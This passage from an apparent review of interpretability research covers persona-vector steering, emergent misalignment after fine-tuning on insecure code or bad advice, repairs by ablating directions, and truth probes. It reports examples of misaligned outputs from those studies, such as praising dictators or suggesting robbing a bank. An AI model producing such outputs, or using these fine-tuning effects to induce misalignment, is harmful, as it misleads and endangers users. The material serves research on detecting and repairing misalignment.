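In both rows, steering lowers compliance by 1 relative to ordinary fine-tuning. In the first row, the steered model refuses more than the original did, while in the second it refuses as much as the original did. Tang and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks on the fine-tuned models but not on the originals, so their results cannot distinguish these two cases. They also used only the unsafe half of XSTest. The safe half would have shown whether the steered models had started to refuse harmless requests.

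The vector might lower compliance even if it contains no compliance component itself, if later layers respond to the trait by refusing less. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports causal evidence that persona and refusal are separate mechanisms and that persona acts on refusal. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) offers weaker evidence of such a connection: steering towards low openness to experience sometimes made a model refuse to interact.

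For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and their direction varied by benchmark. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success began and ended at 48%. The score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%.

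These benchmarks use different requests and judges. XSTest's unsafe requests are worded like safe ones, so an edit that changes a model's responses to openly harmful requests may not change its responses to these. Even the hallucination vector, which brought HarmBench attack success close to zero on both Qwen models, left unsafe XSTest compliance at 25–30% on the smaller model and 37–43% on the larger.

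Every result in the audit comes from a single run, so a change of three or four points may be noise. A rise of 17 points is less likely to be noise, but for Qwen2.5-14B the researchers chose the steering layer by scaling up from the one used in the smaller model, instead of searching for the best one. Steering one layer also suppressed the traits only partly, whereas the developers' follow-up steered every layer and brought hallucination back to its original level. That stronger version could have quite different side effects on refusal.

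### New tasks and several vectors at once

Researchers usually compute persona vectors from short questions. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed 36 vectors for writing styles this way and used them on summaries and emails. In both models they tested, some styles, including second-person narration and the use of headers, lost much of their strength on the new tasks. The tweet style became stronger. Different judges scored the short questions and the new tasks, which may account for part of the gap but would not easily explain why some styles weakened and others strengthened.

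Combining two vectors lowered average trait expression by a further 16 to 40 points compared with steering each trait alone. The only methods that kept coherence scores above 75 on both models rescaled the vectors to the same length and averaged them. With four vectors, most methods produced no clear expression of the traits. This is partly because averaging gives each of the four vectors only a quarter of the total strength. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as the number of traits grows.

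Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits on Qwen3-8B. Both traits persisted in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both lost more than 20 points in the other 40. In all 40 failures, the model showed neither trait strongly by default. This result follows partly from how the researchers define failure, because a trait that the model shows anyway can survive even if its vector does nothing. They also applied both vectors at full strength, so some failures may come from the size of the combined edit rather than a conflict between the traits.

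*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduces interference between vectors by training each new one on activations that already include the earlier ones. Without this step, success with several traits dropped significantly. The method works by training each vector under the conditions in which it will be used, and does not require knowing which components produce the traits.

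### Adding a trait works better than subtracting it

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) computed an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B and had the model divide $100 with another player who had no say in the split. Without steering, the model gave away $15 on average. Adding the vector at strength 3 raised this to $55. Subtracting the vector made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that it gave away more again.

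One explanation is that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions. Another is that the unsteered model was already close to selfish, so there was little to subtract. This fits the finding that telling the model to be selfish changed its altruism ratings very little. The second explanation is more encouraging for repair, because a faulty model does have the trait that needs to be subtracted. Izawa and colleagues could strongly suppress traits that a prompt had induced, and text stayed coherent for longer when they subtracted a vector than when they added one.

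Sun and Zhang also found that a vector for forgiveness made a model's explanations sound more forgiving but, in several games, made its choices less forgiving. In a game about trusting someone after a betrayal, the model steered at high strength wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 as a cautious first step. Most of the persona-vector results above rely on a judge reading the model's text, and such a judge could mistake a change in tone for a change in behaviour.

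### What a finer account of a trait could predict

Izawa and colleagues looked for the model components that produce persona vectors. They computed the vectors throughout Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the direction changed sharply after the attention heads of one layer, then stayed much the same. In each model, the same three heads in that layer contributed most to all six traits. Switching off the main contributing heads in Qwen sharply reduced a prompted trait, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Switching off random heads did not reduce the trait.

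They therefore predicted that steering the three heads would damage the text less than steering the residual stream, which carries much besides the trait. They compared the locations by how much steering at each could change a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The heads were best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For adding humour to Qwen, the heads scored 60.7, against 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP, the usual place to steer.

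This is the clearest case here in which a more detailed account predicted a failure of steering and reduced it. It supports Potts's view that mechanistic knowledge can show where to apply a vector. But some of the gain was possible with less detail. When removing humour from Llama, steering the residual stream just after attention scored 94.0, compared with 40.7 after the MLP and 100 at the heads. The exceptions on Llama also matter for safety, because they came from adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and preventative steering adds traits.

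The same three heads serve all six traits, so identifying them cannot show why a hallucination vector affects refusal so much more than a sycophancy vector. Comparing each trait's vector with the refusal direction might help explain the difference, and it requires only a cosine similarity, without identifying a circuit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for personality traits in *Persona Non Grata*. On Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment between the two directions tracked the safety effects of steering with a single trait. It worked less well for combined traits and other models, and Li and colleagues warn that it is not a universal predictor.

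None of these studies used such a measurement to predict the side effects of preventative steering before training. A follow-up could repeat Tang and colleagues' experiment, adding the vector only at the three heads and using the original models as a baseline. If refusal then stayed near its original level while the trait still fell, locating the heads would have made the repair more specific.

Predicting poor transfer would require knowing which inputs cause the heads to write a trait. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt override steering vectors, and suggests studying personality circuits to learn why steering depends so much on context. Using finer units does not solve this problem by itself. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steers traits through selected latent features but still finds a trade-off with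 language ability, and it does not measure the effect on other traits.

Combined traits interfere, possibly because several vectors act through the same three heads. The head with the strongest effect differs from trait to trait, so if this explanation is right, interference should be worst between traits that rely most on the same head. Izawa and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so this prediction is untested.

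## Emergent misalignment and the search for one direction

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

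Training on bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

If every such data set pushed a model along the same direction, a developer could compute that direction once and use it to repair any affected model. Testing this idea requires care in comparing misalignment rates. In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent and has a low alignment score. The rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so they are comparable only within a study. Models with similar rates can also misbehave in very different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

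### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued for a shared direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update to them. Nadaf describes each misalignment direction as a difference of means between a misaligned copy and the original model. The cosine similarity between directions from different copies was above 0.8 in all but four layers.

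In one copy, 17% of answers were misaligned. Ablating its layer-24 direction reduced the rate to 4% when done at that layer alone and to 0.25% when done at every layer. Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two copies trained on other data with different LoRA settings.

This is strong evidence that the direction works as a repair, but weaker evidence about how fine-tuning causes the fault. One LoRA update in the study could write along only a single vector, which had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the direction from the update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Much of the conversion from what the update writes to the misalignment direction seems to happen in later layers. Ablation works because it acts on the result of that conversion, but it leaves the weights that training changed as they are.

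All the copies came from the same starting model and were trained only on advice, so the results don't show whether other kinds of bad data produce the same direction.

### When a borrowed direction makes misalignment worse

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested datasets that differ more from each other. They fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice and, separately, on insecure code, and computed a misalignment direction from each model. They then ablated each direction from the medical model.

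| Direction ablated from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Its own direction removed about 70% of the misalignment. The direction from the insecure-code model more than tripled it.

The format of the training data seems to explain much of the difference between the directions. In Olmo, the medical direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with a direction from bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the insecure-code direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, it had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a model that had learned only unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. When Li and colleagues rewrote those preferences as code without changing their content, the cosine fell to −0.12. Rewriting the medical advice as code gave a direction that had a cosine of 0.46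 with the original. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

A cosine near zero explains why the borrowed direction failed to help, but not why it did harm. The direction may carry something that suppresses misalignment in the medical model. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer when the first coordinate of its activation exceeds the second by more than 2. An activation of (3,2) then gives a safe answer, and so does (0,2), the result of ablating the first coordinate. Ablating the second coordinate instead gives (3,0) and a misaligned answer, even though the two directions are at right angles.

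Any large edit might also have raised the rate in this model. The comparison cannot rule this out because it has no random direction as a control. The insecure-code direction may also be a poor estimate that partly represents code. Computing it separately on two halves of the examples would show how stable it is.

Whatever the reason, the result shows that no single precomputed direction can repair every case of emergent misalignment. A direction can transfer between models trained on similarly formatted data and still damage other models. This matters most to a developer who does not know what caused the fault. A developer who has the faulty model can easily compute a new direction from it, and in Olmo that direction still helped.

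Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. A repair therefore needs testing on prompts close to the training data, where the fault is likely to be worst.

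Li and colleagues take their result as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. When they instead used a system prompt to tell four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08. But the correlation varied a lot between models, and on Olmo it was −0.66, almost the same as with fine-tuning.

### Whether the direction existed before fine-tuning

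Wang and colleagues favour the persona account, in which a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including bad ones. Under this account, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a bad character because that character makes those examples more likely. If this is right, the relevant directions should already exist in the model before fine-tuning.

Nadaf looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B before any misaligned fine-tuning:

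1. Generate a response under a neutral system prompt.
2. Have the model read that response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as cautious.
3. Average the difference in activations over the response. The words are identical, so the difference reflects who the speaker is supposed to be.
4. Repeat this for many pairs in each of four subject areas, and keep the four directions that account for most of the variation in each area.

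Four directions and all their combinations form a subspace. The subspaces from different subject areas had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would score 0.0008. Some structure of this kind existed before the fine-tuning. But Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already had instruction training, so it may not come from pre-training.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that it does. They identified SAE features that control emergent misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for related text. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

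Nadaf then tested what the subspace does.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add it to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 0.0% → 45.4% | No effect |
| Remove it from the finished misaligned model | Reduced by 36% | Increased by 1.6% |

In this model, the misalignment did not develop without the subspace. Once it had developed, removing the subspace eliminated only about a third of it (95% interval 17% to 52%). The rest may depend on other directions, or the edit may have been too weak. Soligo and colleagues had much more success with a direction computed from the misaligned model, even when they ablated it at only one layer. The two studies used different tests, but the contrast suggests that a direction found in advance may miss part of what fine-tuning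 adds.

The edit that produced the perfect result in the first row also stopped the model from learning the narrow task of giving bad advice, with adherence falling from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf measured adherence and misalignment on the same alignment scale, so the two results are not independent. The edit may have removed a misaligned character specifically, or the model's ability to represent any bad character.

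Nadaf also tried to remove the subspace permanently by editing the weights that write to it. After the edit, adding the persona vectors back produced misalignment as strong as before, and about 97% of the structure had formed again inside the cleared subspace. Like the debiased word embeddings, the edited model still contained most of what the edit was supposed to remove.

Whether fine-tuning uses such a persona can depend on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona direction. A diagnosis based on one training method may therefore be wrong for another.

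### Finding persona features with a sparse autoencoder

The methods so far start from a contrast that a researcher chose. Wang and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, used an SAE to search for the change without specifying what it should look like:

1. Train an SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gives 2.1 million features.
2. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
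3. Steer the original model with each of 1,000 high-ranking features, and keep the ten that produce the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Steer the misaligned models with the same features at a negative strength, and read the texts on which each feature is most active.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several of the others relate to sarcasm.

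The toxic persona feature was useful for detecting misalignment. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones, though this perfect separation is partly a result of selection, because some of the same models were used to rank the features originally. More impressively, the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

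Steering away from the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates.

These repairs still use a single vector, which was found with the SAE. The SAE features also differed between data sets, with each activating a different mixture. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and the resulting models gave more satirical answers. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature, and the insecure-code model had the most unusual mixture.

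Such mixtures might explain why a direction fails to transfer between models that share a feature. Suppose the misalignment directions of two models are (1,3,0) and (1,0,3), where the first coordinate is a shared persona. Their cosine is only 0.1, because the parts specific to each data set are much larger than the shared part. Ablating the shared feature alone might then work on both models, while ablating one model's full direction in the other would mostly remove something irrelevant to the second model. Applying this test to Olmo would show whether the failure there has the same cause.

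The repair that took the least effort in Wang and colleagues' study was further training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%. Good health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps but left the model more likely to write insecure code, so it removed the broad misalignment more completely than the insecure coding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that such repairs may not last. The researchers could misalign realigned models again when they matched the lengths of the training responses. The models' earlier apparent resistance came largely from a difference in those lengths.

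### Ablating directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, tries to stop a model from using unwanted directions during fine-tuning. The researchers compare the original model with a misaligned fine-tune to find candidate directions, either with an SAE or by taking the main directions of change. A person interprets the candidates and selects those that look related to misalignment. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again, ablating the selected directions during training but not afterwards.

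Nadaf reports that CAFT reduced misalignment by roughly a factor of ten, though the size of the effect varied several-fold between models and ways of finding the directions. A human had to interpret the directions, because ablating the largest directions of change without interpreting them removed the misalignment but also ruined the model's performance on the task it was supposed to learn. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as CAFT, so CAFT is most useful when a developer cannot change the data.

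Ablating a direction u during training has two effects. Besides changing the activations, it removes the component along u from the gradient g that travels back through the layers to update the weights:

g → g − (g·u)u

Casademunt and colleagues later separated these effects in the two models they had studied, a Qwen and a Mistral model.

| Version | Component along u in the activations | Component along u in the gradient | Result |
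|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAFT | Removed | Removed | Less misalignment in both models |
| Activations only | Removed | Kept | Slightly worse than CAFT in one model, no benefit in the other |
| Gradients only | Kept | Removed | Most of the benefit of CAFT in the model where the activations-only version failed |

The activations-only version may have failed because the weights still received a gradient along u, so they could build up a component that the ablation hid during training. The component would have reappeared when the ablation ended.

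In the other model, the ablation may have worked like preventative steering, by supplying the trait during training. If the original model's activation along u is −2, for example, ablation raises it to 0, which moves the model towards misalignment. Nobody has confirmed this, and it is unclear why different effects dominate in the two models.

Nadaf also tried blocking a gradient, but misalignment was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. The block only stopped the trained weights from writing directly into the persona subspace. They could still write another vector that later layers turned into the persona, as seems to have happened with Soligo and colleagues' single-vector update. CAFT removes the gradient from the activations themselves, which also removes the signal that earlier weights would need to learn such an indirect route.

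Milder restrictions can fail as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning when a small set of SAE-style features move away from their original values. This suppressed misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task, and the same features worked for several kinds of training data. With longer training, misalignment could return because the behaviour was rerouted through earlier parts of the network. Nadaf's complete removal of the subspace remained effective after a second pass through the data.

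Subtracting a direction is also riskier than ablating it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%. They argue that subtraction pushes the persona coordinate below zero and training compensates by building up more of the persona, which remains once the subtraction stops. This is the reverse of what happens in preventative steering. The result comes from a single run, but ablation under the same training method lowered misalignment in a larger model from 21.4% to 9.8%.

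### How close this comes to a circuit

These studies found directions, features and subspaces that affect misalignment, but they did not trace the circuits involved, meaning which components write to these directions and what later components do with them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, suggest that persona directions select among circuits the model already has. This would explain why steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in the last ones, but no one has yet mapped those circuits. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how their features interact may require circuit-level work.

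Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, come closest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice and computed a difference-of-means misalignment direction for each model. To find the attention heads that write it, they patched one head at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards the direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

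They then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the result is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the fault. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between misaligned models. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, this restored 59–119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned responses.

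The tests used only nine prompts, and the researchers do not claim that the heads form a complete or minimal circuit. The medical model still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so other components must matter too. The researchers did not compare the replacement with ablating the direction itself, or test a model trained on insecure code, which is where the shared direction failed. The replacement also requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one, so for now it is a way to test a diagnosis and offers no advantage over using the original model.

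## Truth directions and false answers

Bad fine-tuning data is only one cause of false answers. A model may also repeat a common misconception, invent details about a person it has no information on, or make a calculation error. Sometimes it gives the right answer in another context, so it already contains the information needed for a repair. If truth corresponds to one direction, a developer could use that direction to detect false answers and steer the model away from them.

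### How Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a direction in three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of two numbers. For further sets, they added "not" to these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

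The negated statements were included to test whether a probe detects truth or only how probable a text is. For plain statements about cities, truth and the probability assigned by the largest model correlated at 0.85. For negated ones, the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A direction that classifies both kinds correctly therefore can't be measuring probability alone.

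Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where the models represent truth. The prompt gave two labelled examples, then stated that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict. They replaced one activation at a time with its value from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". As expected, replacing activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt had an effect. Replacing those at the end of the statement, including its full stop, also had an effect. The model seems to store a summary of the whole statement there, and the researchers took their directions from those activations.

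In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, but the direction separating them sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the largest model they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something cruder, such as how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

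Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a model would learn a truth direction. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so working out whether earlier statements were true helps to predict later ones. The toy model memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false much later. If large models learn to separate them in the same way, their truth directions may partly track how reliable the surrounding text is.

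### Why the difference of means changed the model's judgement more

Marks and Tegmark compared three ways of finding the direction: logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe), the difference of means, and contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates statements from their negations without labels. In the larger models, all three classified new statements about equally well.

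They then added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model for a verdict. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it accepts true ones. For true statements, 1 means that the model rejects them as confidently as it rejects false ones. Each cell below gives the effect on false statements, then on true ones.

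| Source of the direction | Method | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.96 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
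| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to logistic regression tilting a probe to cancel interference from other properties, as with the politeness probe (2,−1).

The size of the edits probably contributed as well. The researchers scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference of means, that step is r itself. For a probe w, it is

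step = (w·r / |w|²) w

which moves the activation along r by only |r| cos²φ, where φ is the angle between w and r. The politeness probe would move the politeness coordinate by 1.6 instead of 2. At an angle of 60 degrees, a probe would cover only a quarter of the distance, so a stronger push along the probe direction might have closed some of the gap. In the largest model, the methods were much closer, and logistic regression had slightly more effect on true statements.

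The last row of the table shows that the difference of means from probable and improbable text, which had nothing to do with facts, changed the smaller model's verdicts nearly as much as the truth directions did, even though directions from this text classified some sets of statements worse than chance. A likely reason is that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements used in the test. The evidence that the truth direction predicts truth is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes verdicts because of truth rather than probability. Repeating the edit on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate the two explanations.

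### Where truth directions stop transferring

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four newer models, using statements that take more and more steps to check. Checking the hardest statements about cities requires counting, for example to see whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The main results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

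| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| City locations, layers 4–10 | Negated city locations | About 0 |
| One-step arithmetic | City locations, negated and joined statements | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |

An AUROC near zero means the probe ranks nearly every false statement above the true ones. In those early layers, the probe detected a property that reverses when a statement contains "not". From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

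With two cities, the model can check two separate facts without counting. With three cities, probes began to do worse even on the task they had been trained on. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.82 for five cities, so much of the information remains linearly readable, but along a different direction from the one that works for two cities.

Adding an instruction also changed the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. Adding an instruction sometimes helped, as transfer from one-step arithmetic to simple facts improved to 1.00. A developer would still need to compute the direction from prompts in the same form as the ones that need repair.

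Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a low AUROC on three-step arithmetic may just mean that the model can't do the sum. Harder statements are also longer, which could explain some of the failures.

The correctness of a model's own answers is more relevant to repair. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven data sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but lost much of their accuracy on most other pairs of data sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes for two of the general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most pairs of probes were below 0.5.

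More varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six data sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. The activations clustered by task, and correct and incorrect answers were separated only within each cluster. Maskey and colleagues found the same arrangement for refused and answered requests.

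"Orthogonal" is too strong for these results, since random directions would have cosines close to zero. Similarity between probes explained only about a third of the variation in how well they transferred (r = 0.59). Because Azizian and colleagues used logistic regression, part of the failure may come from the tilt that Marks and Tegmark describe.

Two tasks can share a truth direction even though their best linear probes point in different directions and transfer badly. Suppose the difference of means is (2,0) in both tasks, and each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each group. The correlation between the coordinates is 0.8 in the first task and −0.8 in the second. The best linear classifiers then point along (1,−0.8) and (1,0.8), which have a cosine of 0.22. If the activations are normally distributed, the first classifier's AUROC drops from 0.99 on its own task to 0.80 on the other,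 while the difference of means scores 0.92 on both. Poulis and colleagues also used logistic regression, so comparing differences of means across the same tasks would be a useful check on both studies.

### Steering a model towards truthful answers

A few months before Marks and Tegmark's paper, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had already used truth directions to change the answers a model writes. They worked with TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target things that people often believe wrongly. On this benchmark, a probe on the activations of LLaMA-7B was about 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers. The repair has four steps:

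1. Have the model read each question with a true or a false answer, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head, and keep the K heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples.
3. For each of these heads, compute the difference-of-means direction, scale it to a unit vector θ, and measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
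4. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token.

The researchers chose 48 heads and a strength α of 15. Because the added vectors never change, a developer can store them in the model's bias terms, so the repair adds almost no computation when the model runs.

In the table below, the "truthful and informative" score is the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered model on ordinary web text. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions.

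| Model and method | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 0 |
| With fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 0.01 |
| With examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | — |
| With the intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 0.40 |
| With examples and the intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% | — |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 0 |
| Alpaca with the intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 0.61 |
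| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 0 |
| Vicuna with the intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% | 1.41 |

The gains are large, but on LLaMA-7B, putting examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention. The intervention also made answers less informative. The informative share of Vicuna's answers (the third column divided by the second) fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna's error in predicting ordinary web text also rose considerably, from 2.63 to 3.36.

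The intervention hardly changed how LLaMA-7B ranked ready-made answers. In the same experiment, the share of questions for which it gave a truthful answer the highest probability rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The intervention may therefore have changed how the model begins or phrases an answer more than which claims it assigns high probability to.

In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each type of direction, which addresses the earlier worry about the size of the edits. The difference of means still did best, with a truthful-and-informative score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe direction, 33.4% for contrast-consistent search and 31.2% for a random direction. Selecting heads also helped, since steering every head scored only 35.4%. This gives some support to Potts's view that knowing the mechanism improves steering, although Li and colleagues chose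 heads by how well they predict truth and did not test what the heads do.

The same edit also produced small gains in multiple-choice accuracy on questions that were not used to develop it: 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.4 on MMLU.

Later attempts to steer towards correct answers have been less successful, although the two below do not repeat the original experiment. In the medical study described at the start, steering along the direction that separated incorrect from correct answers made performance worse. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B both ways along a direction for correctness and found similar effects. Few answers changed, and they were mostly the same borderline ones each time.

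The kind of question may explain the difference. For a common misconception, the model has probably learned both the popular answer and the correct one, so a small change to its activations can switch its output from the first to the second. If the model never learned the fact, a general truth direction cannot supply it, and the best available repair is to make the model decline to answer.

### The known-entity circuit

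Whether a model declines to answer a question depends partly on whether it recognises the name in it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

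They then searched for SAE features that tell the two groups apart. A feature's score for detecting unknown names is

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. To find a feature that works for names in general, the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and kept the feature with the highest. In the smaller Gemma model, the selected feature was active on invented names such as "Wilson Brown" and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men". They also found a known-entity feature by searching for the opposite pattern.

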